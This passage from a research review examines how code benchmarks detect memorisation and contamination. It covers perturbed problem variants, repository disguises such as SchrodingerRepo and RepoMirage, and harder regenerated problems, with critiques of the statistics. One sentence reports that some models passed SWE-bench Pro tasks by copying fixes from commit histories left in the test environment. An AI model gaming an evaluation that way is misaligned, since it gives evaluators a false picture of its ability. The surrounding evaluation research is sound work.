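| BigCodeBench (five models) | 0.054 | 0.459 |

The smallest model solved too few BigCodeBench seeds to be included. On MBPP+, all six models did slightly better on the reworded seeds, and those gains are counted as zero.

GPT-5's style is therefore a poor explanation for most of the drop. Added difficulty doesn't explain most of it either, if the programmers' ratings are right. Suppose a model failed every BigCodeBench variant they rated harder and gained nothing from the easier ones. If the seeds it had solved were spread evenly over the benchmark, the relative drop would be about 11%, far less than 46%.

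However, a memorised solution still passes the reworded seeds, so if some seeds had leaked, memorisation could have hidden a real drop in performance caused by the new wording. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also point out that the control does not rule out other explanations, such as unfamiliar kinds of task or a general difficulty in adapting to changed requirements.

### Larger models and different edits

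Larger models' scores fell less on the variants. On MBPP+, the relative drop was 27% for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 4% for the 14-billion one, and the 32-billion one scored higher on the variants than on the seeds. On BigCodeBench, the drop was 58% at 1.5 billion parameters and still 39% at 32 billion.

The index on MBPP+ fell from 0.072 for the smallest model to 0.011 for the 14-billion-parameter model. Dividing each index by the relative drop gives a similarity of about 0.27 for both models. The larger model's programs resembled the old solutions just as much, so the index improved only because that model solved more variants. This is a reason to publish the similarity and the relative drop as well as their product.

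The size of the drop also depended on the kind of edit. The table gives relative drops for the general-purpose Qwen-2.5 models, leaving out kinds of edit with fewer than 50 variants in a benchmark.

| Edit | Example | MBPP+, 0.5B | MBPP+, 14B | BigCodeBench, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed constraint | A different bound or loop step | 38% | 24% | 33% |
| Transformed data | Take logarithms before the main calculation | 35% | 7% | 45% |
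| Reversed logic | Minimum instead of maximum | 33% | 0% | 36% |
| Swapped component | Maximum instead of sum | 9% | 5% | 30% |
| Changed workflow | Add a compression step | too few | too few | 40% |

On MBPP+, the 14-billion-parameter model solved about 55 of the 68 problems with reversed logic, compared with 49 of their seeds. If repeating old solutions caused most failures, this should be one of the worst categories, because the wording hardly changes and the old program almost fits. On BigCodeBench, the model's largest drops came from transformed data and changed workflows, which often add a step. These drops seem to come more from the added work than from recalling old solutions, although the workflow figure is based on only 50 variants, of which the model solved nine instead of 15.

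An example from the first version of the paper shows how easily a reasoning error can be mistaken for memorisation. The seed problem is to find the area of a rectangle, and the variant is to find it from the perimeter and one side. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B subtracted twice the side from the perimeter but did not halve the result. Chen, Zhang and colleagues count this as memorisation, but it is a mistake in the algebra that the variant added. Two fine-tuned versions of the model multiplied the perimeter by the side, applying the old program to the new inputs. This is a much better example of what the design is meant to catch.

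### Fine-tuning on the old solutions

In the first version of the paper, the researchers also deliberately contaminated a model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 226 MBPP+ problems with their solutions, held back 57 others, and tested the model on rewrites of the 226. They measured similarity by comparing syntax trees, which represent a program's structure and ignore its layout.

| Measure | Before | After 20 rounds | After 60 rounds |
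|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked problems solved | 61.5% | 82.3% | 94.2% |
| Reworded versions solved | 62.8% | 81.4% | 92.5% |
| Versions with changed logic solved | 44.2% | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| Held-back problems solved | 56.1% | 47.4% | 45.6% |
| Similarity to the old solutions | 0.157 | 0.499 | 0.612 |
| Similarity to the new solutions | 0.230 | 0.234 | 0.279 |

The last two rows are measured on the versions with changed logic. Before the leak, the model's programs for these versions were closer to the new solutions, and afterwards they were much closer to the old ones. So memorisation does make the model repeat old solutions, which is what this test is designed to detect. Rewording the problems revealed almost nothing about the leak, because scores on the reworded problems rose along with scores on the originals.

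"Harmful" is a strong word for this result, though, because the model solved 97 of the 226 changed problems after 60 rounds, compared with 100 before. The later index, calculated from these figures, rises from 0.04 to 0.33, mainly because the model copies more and does better on the leaked seeds, so it is a better sign of copying than of lost ability.

A second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, lost more on the changed problems, dropping from 42.0% to 19.0% after 20 rounds. Its score on the held-back problems also fell, from 35.1% to 14.0%, so much of the loss was probably general damage from the training.

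In the revised paper, Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of training the base model Llama-3.1-8B. Supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce the reference solution, raised the index from 0.072 to 0.182. Similarity rose from 0.19 to 0.41, and the relative drop rose from 37% to 44%. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a program only if it passes all the tests, raised the index to just 0.080. It also improved the score on the original problems, but by less than fine-tuning did.

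The difference makes sense because reinforcement learning never shows the model the old program's text. The researchers warn against concluding from a few models that reinforcement learning is better in general. If a developer trained a model on benchmark problems with reinforcement learning, the index might barely change, so anyone using it to look for contamination could miss this training.

### What the index cannot show about training data

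Chen, Zhang and colleagues present the index as a measure of behaviour. A high value means that a model fails the changed problems while writing programs similar to the old solutions. It does not show that any particular problem was in the training data, since the model may have learned the usual solution from other code.

To show that exposure made the difference, researchers need a similar model without it. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, used open models with public training data and saved copies from different stages of training. For each function in the data, they gave its opening lines to a copy from after the model had trained on that data and to a reference copy from before. They then ran the completions on about ten inputs and compared the results with those of the original function. A function counted as functionally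 memorised if three things were true:

- the later copy's program behaved like the original on at least 80% of the inputs;
- the program's text was not close to the original's;
- the reference copy's program did not behave like the original.

Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions. The sample contained only functions with distinctive logic, such as business rules, so the rates do not apply to code in general.

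A 32-billion-parameter model reproduced 1.6% of one set of Python functions almost word for word. The reference copy had already reproduced 1.2%, so the 1.6% rate alone is weak evidence of memorisation. The reference copy may have been trained on near-identical code earlier, or the functions may have been easy to predict.

Comparing text missed over 90% of the functions that the tests flagged, so a model can repeat an old solution's logic in code that looks different. A similarity score may therefore be too low as well as too high. The 32-billion-parameter model memorised 20% to 70% more functions than its 7-billion-parameter version, yet larger models do better on problems with one rule changed. Larger models seem to memorise more but also to be better at avoiding a memorised solution when it does not fit. A low index is therefore weak evidence that a model has memorised little.

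### Counting the old answers

Testers can also check directly whether a wrong answer is the old answer. In *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, researchers gave models a short program and an input and asked for the output. They then changed one element of the program, such as `+` to `−`, `<` to `<=`, or 1 to 0. Among the changes that altered the output, they chose the one that kept the executed lines most similar to the original run. A model has reverted if it gives the original program's output for the changed program.

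The test excludes programs that return true or false, because every wrong answer to those would count as a reversion. The familiar programs in the table are 112 common list functions that GPT-4o wrote, and the unfamiliar ones are 100 random combinations of list operations. All figures are percentages of answers.

| Model | Familiar, original: correct | Familiar, changed: correct | Familiar, changed: reverted | Unfamiliar, original: correct | Unfamiliar, changed: correct | Unfamiliar, changed: reverted |
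|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 91.7 | 37.3 | 54.0 | 45.8 | 45.5 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 99.6 | 73.4 | 26.1 | 85.7 | 87.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 80.1 | 16.0 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 0.2 |
| o3-mini | 100.0 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 98.7 | 98.5 | 0.0 |

This is a stronger test than the index because it includes unfamiliar programs. The same kind of change barely lowered the models' scores on those programs, so the change does not in itself make a program harder. DeepSeek-Coder's score fell 54 points on familiar programs because it gave answers that fit the original versions.

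A program may be familiar to a model even if it did not leak into the training data. To test for leaks, the researchers used solutions to LeetCode contests from before and after the models' training cutoffs. They also counted the reverse error, in which a model gives the changed program's output for the original, to measure how often models confuse the two outputs for reasons unrelated to familiarity. On the older contests, DeepSeek-Coder 33B reverted in 29.8% of answers and made the reverse error in 10.6%, a difference of 19 percentage points. On the newer ones, the rates were 16.0% and 12.8%, a difference of 3 points.

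That is what one would expect if the model had seen many of the older solutions. GPT-4o's difference shrank less, from about 11 points to 5. It still favoured original programs it could not have seen, presumably because new contest solutions contain old patterns. Reverting to the old solution is therefore good evidence that a model followed a habit, but weaker evidence about where the habit came from.

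The measure also applies to writing code. A tester can run the old reference solution and the model's failed program on the variant's inputs, and count how often their outputs match on inputs where the old and new solutions differ. This would also detect an old solution written with different code, which a text comparison can miss. For a baseline, the tester can run the same check on the seeds and count how often a model's wrong programs happen to behave like the variant's solution.

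By January 2025, when OpenAI released o3-mini, the best model tested no longer reverted to the old solution on this task, but models still reverted on others. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) tested models on elementary-school problems with subtly changed conditions, and o3-mini at its high setting was among the models whose scores fell by more than 60%. The paper raises the possibility that models mistake a changed condition for a typing error, though this explanation is less plausible for a program than for a word problem. In *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026), Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues gave three frontier models digital-logic problems that redefined a standard operator, and the models kept going back to its usual meaning. They could do this without having seen a leaked problem, since the usual meaning appears in every textbook.

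Models can also fail on unfamiliar material without repeating an old answer. *MemoReason* (2026) pairs questions about real documents with questions of the same structure about invented ones. Accuracy fell by up to 15.7% on the invented versions, but the wrong answers were rarely the real-world answers. If the researchers had measured only the drop, they could easily have mistaken it for recitation.

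### Memorization advantage

Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, start from a different idea, which is that a memorised answer collapses suddenly when the prompt changes a little, while a real skill declines gradually. They tested eight open code models on 19 benchmarks, including code generation, program repair and the detection of security flaws. They reworded descriptions, or replaced variable names in code with random ones, in steps of increasing strength. The sensitivity of a model on a problem is its largest loss between one step and the next:

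sensitivity = max over k of [score at step k − score at step k+1]

If a model's scores are 0.9, 0.85, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.35, its sensitivity is 0.45. If the scores are 0.9, 0.75, 0.6, 0.45 and 0.3, its sensitivity is only 0.15, although the total loss is larger. Djiré and colleagues treat unusually high sensitivity as a sign of a "memorization advantage", the benefit a model gets from having seen a problem before.

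StarCoder's sensitivity on APPS, a set of 10,000 programming problems, was about 0.8, far above that of the other models. This fits its training data, which included APPS. The data also included CodeContest, another of the benchmarks tested, but StarCoder did not stand out there in the same way, so the method seems to have detected the APPS leak and missed the CodeContest one.

Its most surprising results concern two benchmarks that researchers often suspect have leaked. Defects4J, a collection of 854 bugs from real Java projects, had sensitivities of 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 for the other repair benchmarks. CVEFixes, which collects fixes for known security flaws, stayed below 0.1 for every model. Djiré and colleagues take this as a sign that models may have learned general patterns from this material instead of memorising it.

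They also warn that a model that has seen many near-copies of the same code may tolerate small changes around that code without understanding it any better. The planted leak in *Memorize or Generalize?* supports this warning, because rewording barely lowered the score of a model that had certainly memorised the problems. A model that gives the same answer to every question would also have no sensitivity.

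High sensitivity is also ambiguous, because a model may lack the knowledge to handle a harder prompt. Sensitivity was 0.4 to 0.7 for generating tests and 0.2 to 0.4 for generating code. Djiré and colleagues attribute the difference to test generation being the harder task.

All their changes preserve the problem's meaning, so an old solution stays correct. The missing test for Defects4J is to change what the repaired code should do and see whether the models still write the original repair.

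## Rewriting the repositories behind software engineering tasks

A repair task from a real project gives a model many more ways to recognise it than a HumanEval problem does. The projects in SWE-bench Verified average about 760 Python files each. In training, a model may have seen a project's name, its classes, the bug report (the GitHub issue), later versions of the code and the repair itself. Rewording the issue disguises only one of these. Changing the code disguises more, but an edit can break something else, fix the bug by accident or make the project harder to understand.

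### What models remember of SWE-bench Verified

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, it published examples of what models had remembered. GPT-5.2 was given only a task's identifier and a hint that a Django login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It reproduced the check that the fix had added exactly, including a condition on the password that the hint hadn't mentioned. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted the lines that a fix had deleted from the astronomy library Astropy, along with their comment. Those lines had been in Astropy's public code until the fix, so quoting them shows that the model knew Astropy but is weaker evidence that it had seen the task.

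A third example shows that a model can learn part of a solution from documentation, without seeing the benchmark or the repair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not clearly specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, a detail that appears in the release notes.

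OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 tasks showed strong signs of a leak. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides such a count. Human experts split each issue into small pieces of information and revealed them to a model one round at a time, from general to specific. The model also received the task's identifier but couldn't see the code. After each round, the experts checked whether the model's answer contained details of the task that they had not yet revealed. They sorted the evidence into four grades: nothing useful, the affected files or names, the logic of the repair, and actual lines of the patch or tests.

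Every model tested showed clear signs of a leak on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled details of the patch or tests on more than 18% (at least 90 tasks). The lower grades are weaker evidence because someone who knows Django could guess that a problem with checking usernames is in a file called `validators.py`, and guessing gets easier as more of the issue is revealed. Repeating the procedure on issues newer than the models would show how often such guesses succeed.

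Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, made this kind of comparison with a simpler test. They gave ten models an issue and the project's name, and asked which file needed changing. The table shows averages of the scores in the paper's charts. The last column covers only issues that don't mention a file path or an import.

| Source of the issues | Tasks | Right file, all issues | Right file, no path or import in the issue |
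|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 200 | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 217 | 50.0% | 39.0% |
| Seven other popular projects | 245 | 50.4% | 37.4% |

(The paper's text gives a range of 50–68% for the newer issues, while its chart shows 43–59%.)

Liang and colleagues conclude that models have memorized specific tasks and are biased towards the 12 projects in SWE-bench. The averages support only the first conclusion. If models had learned those projects unusually well, they should score higher on new issues from them than on issues from other projects, but the two scores are almost the same. The other projects include NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, which models have presumably learned just as well, so the comparison does not show how much better models do on popular projects than on obscure ones.

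A second test did find a small advantage for the familiar projects. Liang and colleagues removed the repaired functions from a file and asked models to write them. They then measured the share of five-token sequences in the answer that also appeared in the real code (a token is a word or part of one). For Claude 4 Opus, the overlap was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on the other popular projects. The overlap fell by about 17 points from the benchmark to newer issues, and by only about four more on other projects. Newer issues may involve files that the models had never seen or repairs that are harder to predict, which could explain some of the 17-point drop.

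However, agents rarely submit the original repair word for word. A comparison on the benchmark's own site (SWE-bench, 2025) found that, on average, 6.7% of an entry's patches for SWE-bench Verified contained the whole official repair. Apart from one faulty upload, no entry exceeded 13%. Some of these matches will be short repairs with only one obvious form. The low rate does not rule out memorisation, because a model can reword a memorised repair, as Meeus and colleagues found for single functions.

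Switching to another benchmark has not solved the problem. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder leaks and no model had reproduced a complete patch. It withdrew the recommendation later that year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories, which were available in the test environment. Changing the names or the issue would not have prevented this unless the history was also hidden.

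### Four ways to disguise a repository

Chen, Yang and colleagues built SchrodingerRepo to test how much models depend on a project's familiar appearance. It changes the appearance in four ways, which testers can use separately or together:

1. Reword the issue. One language model rewrites it, dropping details that don't affect the task. Another checks that no requirement is missing, and a human engineer reviews the result.
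2. Rename the project's own files, modules, classes, functions and variables. Python's built-in names and those of outside libraries stay the same.
3. Reorder the functions and classes within a file.
4. Rewrite the code near the repair so that it looks different but behaves the same.

The renaming works on parts of names. If `Query` becomes `Ledger` and `Set` becomes `Suite`, Django's class `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, and every other name containing `Query` changes the same way. A random seed selects the replacements, so a tester can create a new version for each run.

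The files on disk keep their old names. A translator sits between the agent and the project and replaces the names in everything the agent reads, including the issue and error messages. When the agent runs a command or edits a file, the translator changes the names back. It records the replacements the agent has seen and reverses only those, so it doesn't alter an ordinary word that happens to match a substitute name. This avoids the risk of breaking hundreds of files, but any translation error would count as a failure by the model.

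Python runs a file from top to bottom, so definitions cannot be reordered freely. If class B inherits from class A, A must come first. SchrodingerRepo therefore finds the dependencies between definitions and randomly picks an order that satisfies them. Some code, such as a statement between two functions, must stay in place, and definitions never move past it.

The researchers limited the reordering to files that the official fix changes, and the rewriting to the affected code in those files, because doing this for whole projects would have been too expensive. The measured effects may therefore be smaller than those of a full rewrite. The limit could also help an agent, because a passage in a noticeably different style may mark the place that needs editing. Anyone copying the method should also rewrite some unrelated passages and make sure that the version-control system doesn't list the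 altered files as changed.

### Keeping the bug in place

A model that rewrites faulty code may accidentally fix the bug or introduce another. Chen, Yang and colleagues therefore run the benchmark's tests on every reordered or rewritten version before giving it to an agent. They keep a version only if all the tests that passed before still pass and all the tests for the bug still fail. For each of the four changes, reviewers also compared 100 randomly chosen tasks with the originals and confirmed that the task and the available information were the same.

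The tests can confirm that two versions behave the same only in the situations the tests cover. Yu and colleagues showed that many tests in SWE-bench Verified are weak, so a rewrite could change untested behaviour and still pass. It could even replace the original bug with a different one that makes the same tests fail. Running both versions on many new inputs and comparing the outputs would catch more of these errors.

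For grading, SchrodingerRepo compares each file at the end of the run with the original and submits the differences as the patch. These differences include the reordered and rewritten code, so the patch can be much longer than the agent's own edit. A tester who wants to measure how closely the agent's repair resembles the official one should first separate the agent's edit from the other changes.

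### What each change cost

Chen, Yang and colleagues tested four models with mini-swe-agent, a simple agent that acts by running shell commands. They ran each task with three seeds and averaged the results. The table shows pass@1 on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified for three of the models.

| Version of the task | GPT 5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
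| Reworded issue | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
| New names | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
| Reordered definitions | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% |
| Rewritten code near the repair | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
| All four changes | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |

The full disguise lowered these models' scores by 6.0 to 11.2 percentage points, or 30 to 56 fewer tasks solved. The fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, dropped the most, by 14.4 points, from 56.7% to 42.3%. It attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of a leak, so its drop is not comparable with the others.

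Those 300 tasks could have provided a more direct test. If memory of particular tasks causes the drop, a model's pass rate should fall more on tasks whose repair it can recall than on tasks where it recalls nothing. Chen, Yang and colleagues have the recall grades and pass rates needed for this comparison, but report only overall drops.

Renaming had the largest effect, lowering scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, compared with 0.8 to 3.4 for reordering and 1.2 to 2.8 for rewriting. The researchers conclude that models' familiarity with a project is spread over all levels of its appearance. GPT-5.4-mini's results fit that conclusion, since it lost nearly five points more with all four changes than with renaming alone, but DeepSeek-v4-Flash scored 66.8% in both cases, which does not fit.

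Rewording the issue lowered scores by at most two points. Models may still have memorised the issues, because an agent that reads a reworded issue still sees Django's files and classes and can recognise the task from them. Rewording also revealed almost nothing about the planted leak in the previous section.

*Saving SWE-Bench* (Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, 2025) rewrites formal issues as realistic requests of the kind a user would make to a coding assistant. A drop in score after this rewrite is hard to use as evidence of a leak, because the request may omit the error message or the steps that reproduce the bug. The agent then has less information, whether or not it has seen the issue before. The comparison is more useful for estimating how well an agent would handle such requests in practice.

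The scores in the table are far below the best scores of 2026. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 65% with the same agent for GPT-5, which is slightly older than GPT 5.1. Chen, Yang and colleagues used default settings, which may have limited how much their models reasoned. We therefore don't know how much the score of a frontier model at full reasoning effort would drop when the repositories are rewritten.

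### Longer searches for the same repair

The disguise also made the agents take about twice as many actions. GPT-5.4-mini's average rose from 11 to 20 actions per task, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's from 46 to 100. Both models read about three and a half times as much text. They spent between 81.6% and 83.6% of the additional actions exploring the project by moving between folders, searching, reading files and running small experiments. The rest were edits and tests.

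Most of GPT-5.4-mini's additional actions were reading and searching, while 31% of DeepSeek-v4-Flash's were experiments, such as running a few lines of code to see what a function does. DeepSeek-v4-Flash also lost less of its score, perhaps because it explored more readily.

When a field has a fixed list of choices, Django automatically creates a method that returns the readable label for the current choice. In one task, agents had to fix a bug where this method overwrites one that the user has written. The fix is to check whether the method already exists before creating it. In the original project, the agent searched for `get_.*_display` in the folder for database models and immediately found the faulty code.

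In the disguised project, the relevant file was in a folder named `storage_engine/object_models/entries`, and the method's name followed the pattern `render_%s_label`. The agent listed the project's files and searched the code and the tests. After finding the right place, it read related code and built a small example to confirm the problem. It submitted the same patch as before, but needed 217 actions instead of 37.

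Each run had a limit of 250 actions, so this agent came close to running out. DeepSeek-v4-Flash averaged 100 actions on disguised tasks, and some of its runs may have hit the limit. Those runs would have failed because the search took too long, and the agent might have found the repair with more actions. A tester can check this by counting the runs that reach the limit and repeating them with a higher one.

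### A control with 110 newer tasks

The disguise might lower scores because it makes the tasks harder. To check this, Chen, Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 control tasks that SWE-rebench collected after the model's release. It solved 19 tasks (17.27%) with the disguise and 19 without. They conclude that the disguise removes familiar cues without making the tasks harder.

The sample is too small to support this conclusion. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost 24% of the tasks it had solved when the disguise was applied. The same proportion of 19 tasks is four or five. If four tasks changed from pass to fail and four from fail to pass, the standard error of the difference would be √8, or 2.8 tasks, and a 95% interval would extend about 5.5 tasks either side of zero. A loss of four or five tasks lies inside that interval, so the control could easily have missed it.

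The number of actions is more informative, because all 110 tasks contribute to it. The disguise increased actions by 8% and text read by 22% on the newer tasks, compared with 76% and 255% on SWE-bench Verified. If new names were equally confusing in both sets, the increases should have been closer. However, the sets are not a close match, because they contain different projects and GPT-5.4-mini solved far fewer of the newer tasks even without the disguise.

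Chen, Yang and colleagues also noticed that the additional effort on the newer tasks was greater in old, widely used projects. The model could not have seen those tasks during training, but it probably knew the projects. This suggests that knowing a project makes a difference even when the task is new.

A better control would use new issues from the same projects, as Liang and colleagues did for file names, so that only the task would be new. If rewriting the repository lowered scores on new Django issues as much as on old ones, leaked tasks could not be the cause. The drop would have to come from models' general familiarity with Django or from the difficulty of working with strange names.

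### Lost memories or lost information

There is evidence that new names can hurt a model both by hiding code it has memorised and by removing useful information. *When Names Disappear* (2025) gave models new inputs for programs from a known dataset and counted how often they answered with the output for the original input. They did this much less often after the names in the programs were changed, and in many cases not at all, so familiar names help models retrieve memorised answers.

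But names also describe what code does. `QuerySet` suggests a set of results from a database query, and `LedgerSuite` suggests bookkeeping. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with smaller code models in which misleading names lowered performance more than random strings did. SchrodingerRepo's substitutes are real words chosen to look plausible, so some may mislead. Testers could compare them with meaningless names and with accurate synonyms, which would keep most of the information while hiding the familiar text.

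Results on questions about code also suggest that the names carry information. Chen, Yang and colleagues disguised three projects from SWE-QA, a benchmark of questions about how a project works. GPT-5.4-mini's answer-quality score fell from 70.4 to 65.7, and new names alone accounted for four of those points. DeepSeek-v4-Flash lost only half a point but needed 43% more actions. These questions involve no repair that a model could remember, although it might still have seen the projects.

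Renaming can also make an agent fail the benchmark's tests even when its repair works. OpenAI's audit found that about 49 tasks have tests that enforce details the issue doesn't state, such as the name of a new function. An agent that recognises Django might guess the name its maintainers would choose, from memory or from knowledge of their habits, but it is much less likely to do so when it sees invented names. Testers should leave out these tasks or report them separately.

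RepoMirage offers another explanation for drops of this kind. Li, Zhang and colleagues also changed the projects in SWE-bench Verified while keeping their behaviour the same:

- they replaced each direct import with a chain through four extra files;
- they renamed the file that needed repair and placed similar-looking fake files nearby;
- they moved constants out of the code into separate data files.

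The average score of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the average number of files they opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. Li, Zhang and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the models are weak at connecting information from several files. GPT-5 had opened only one file in 54% of the original tasks it solved.

These changes make a project harder to work with even for a person who has never seen it, because anyone would have to follow the chains and reject the fake files. The drop is therefore weaker evidence of memorisation than the drops in SchrodingerRepo, even though it is larger.

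RepoMirage also suggests a way to tell whether a score drops because renaming removed useful information or because the model can no longer draw on its memory of the project. In a related set of tasks, models had to restore a missing link in an import chain. GPT-5 succeeded in 11% of these tasks, and in 82% when Li, Zhang and colleagues gave it a short description of how they had changed the project. Testers could give agents a similar guide to a renamed project, using the new names to explain what each folder and main class does. This would restore information without restoring the familiar names. If the score returned to its old level, lost information would be the likelier cause of the drop. For a fair comparison, testers should also give the agent an equivalent guide to the original project.

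### Whether knowing Django is contamination

A programmer who has used Django for years will repair it faster than a newcomer, and that isn't cheating. Knowing which folder holds Django's field classes isn't contamination either, because that knowledge includes none of the benchmark's problems or solutions.

Every repair in SWE-bench Verified later became part of the project it fixed. Training on a current copy of Django therefore exposes a model to the repaired functions, even if its developer removed the benchmark and all discussion of the issues from the training data. The model may then reproduce a fix without having seen any description of the bug. Release notes can have the same effect, as with `edit_only`.

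One way to distinguish ordinary expertise from contamination is to ask whether an expert could have known the fact before the repair. An expert could have known where Django creates its display methods, but not the name of a parameter that didn't exist yet. This rule is hard to apply to a pass rate, because a model that finds the right file in one step may be relying on either kind of knowledge.

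How much the distinction matters depends on what the score is for. A team that maintains a Django application benefits from a model that knows Django, so the original names give the more realistic test. A company with private code needs to know how well a model handles unfamiliar projects. Familiarity with the test project then inflates the score even if no task has leaked, and a disguised project may give a better estimate. That estimate may still be too low, since names in private code usually make sense.

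### Changing a test and running it again

None of SchrodingerRepo's changes alter the correct repair, so an agent that recognizes the original repository despite them can still use a repair it remembers. RepoReason, the benchmark Li, Su and Lyu (2026) present in *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications*, instead changes the answer but not the project.

Each task is a test with one value missing, taken from one of seven Python libraries. In one example, a test creates a cache with room for two items and adds two. The model must work out that `len(cache)` returns 2. It can read the library's code but cannot run anything. Many of the original tests are public, so a model may have memorized their values.

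To create a new version, GPT-5.2 changes the test's inputs and constants, renames its local variables and replaces each check with a command that prints the value. A script runs the test and records what the library returns. GPT-5.2 then rewrites the checks with the recorded values. For instance, if the new test made room for three items and added three, the answer would become 3.

A new test must run without errors, pass its own checks and contain the same calls to the library as the original. The last condition is meant to keep the reasoning equally difficult, but the script only searches for the name of each call, so it would not detect that a call now runs 20 times instead of twice. Because the answers come from running the code, a mistake by GPT-5.2 cannot produce a wrong answer key the way it can when a model writes the reference solution.

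Li, Su and Lyu tested DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus on the tasks with and without these changes. It answered 73.15% of the original tasks correctly and 60.96% of the changed ones, a drop of 12.19 percentage points. They also report a "memorization rate" of 10.71%, which they define as the share of tasks that the model solves in the original version but not in the changed one.

These figures can't both describe the same set of tasks. If every original has one changed version, the drop equals the share of tasks solved only in the original version minus the share solved only in the changed version. The drop therefore can't be larger than the first share, but the reported drop is 12.19 and that share is 10.71. The two accuracy figures probably come from sets that don't fully match, and some of the drop may come from one set being harder than the other.

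The rate would not measure memorisation even if the sets matched. Suppose a model has memorised nothing and has a 90% chance of solving either version of any task. It will solve the original and fail the changed version 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1) by chance. It will do the reverse equally often, so reporting both rates would show no real difference between the versions.

RepoReason's records include the original value for every test, so here too a tester could count how often a model gives the old answer. A model that answers 2 when the cache now holds three items may have remembered the original test.

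## Making saturated problems hard again

The rewrites in the last three sections were mostly meant to keep a problem about as hard as before. When the best models solve nearly every problem, testers may want harder ones instead. EvoEval uses its Difficult prompt to generate harder problems, but does not check that models fail them more often. *BenchEvolver*, from the University of California, Berkeley and Tsinghua University, keeps a variant only if strong models do worse on it than on the seed problem. This separates the best models again, but because the variants are selected for lower scores, the drop in score is very weak evidence of contamination.

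### A new algorithm for an old problem

Copy Arrays, a seed problem from LiveCodeBench, gives a list of numbers and bounds for each position. The task is to count the lists that stay within the bounds and have the same differences between neighbours as the original. Every such list is the original with the same constant added to each number, and the constants that work form an unbroken range, so one pass over the list is enough to count them.

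The generator replaced the differences with XORs of the numbers' binary digits. Suppose the original list is 4, 5, and the new list must have a first number between 1 and 6 and a second between 3 and 4. The first number can be 2 or 3 in the seed problem, but 2 or 5 in the variant. The valid numbers no longer form an unbroken range, so the old method fails, and a fast program has to build them one binary digit at a time. According to the *BenchEvolver* project page, models solved the seed in eight of eight attempts and the variant in four of eight.

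Each variant of a LiveCodeBench problem comes out of a loop:

1. The generator changes the seed's reference solution so that the problem needs a different algorithm, and explains why the old one no longer works.
2. It writes a description from the new code. If the code and the generator's own notes conflict, the code decides. Where several answers would be valid, the description must state which one to return.
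3. It writes a program that produces small, medium, large and stress-test inputs. Running the new solution on them gives the expected outputs.
4. A model that sees only the description writes a brute-force solver, a slow program that simply tries every possibility. A separate reading of the description, without any code, gives answers for the examples. If these answers, the brute-force solver and the new solution disagree, the generator repairs whichever part seems wrong. It gets three repairs before the loop drops the variant.
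5. A panel of two target models attempts the variant four times each. The loop accepts it only if they fail clearly more often than on the seed, and at least about as often as on the previous accepted variant.
6. The loop records what worked, what failed and which mistakes the panel made. The accepted variant becomes the starting point for the next round.

The records also go back into the generator's prompt, which lists the panel's reasoning errors as weaknesses to exploit. A second set of records covers all the seeds, so that the generator does not apply the same idea to every seed. For each seed, the loop runs at most ten rounds, accepts at most three variants, and stops after four rejections in a row.

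The brute-force solver is too slow for large inputs, so the expected outputs there come only from the reference solution. If that solution is wrong only on large inputs, correct programs fail and the loop counts their failures as evidence that the problem is hard. A second efficient solution, written by another model, would be a useful check.

### Solution first or description first

The researchers ran three versions of the loop on the same 65 seeds to measure what each part adds, using GPT-5.4-mini as the generator. Claude Opus 4.7 then judged the validity rate, the share of accepted variants whose description, solution and tests describe the same task.

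| Procedure | Seeds with an accepted variant | Validity rate |
|---|---|---|
| Description first | 29 of 65 | 79.3% |
| Solution first, without memory | 37 of 65 | 86.2% |
| Full loop | 45 of 65 | 97.7% |

A seed can have up to three accepted variants, so the description-first rate is based on 29 to 87 variants and the full loop's on 45 to 135. At the lowest counts, about six of 29 description-first variants were faulty, compared with one of 45 from the full loop, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. The gain from memory is less certain, since five of 37 variants were faulty without it and one of 45 with it, which could be chance. The validity rate also depended on the generator. With the full loop, it was 93.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 89.9% for Gemini 3 Flash.

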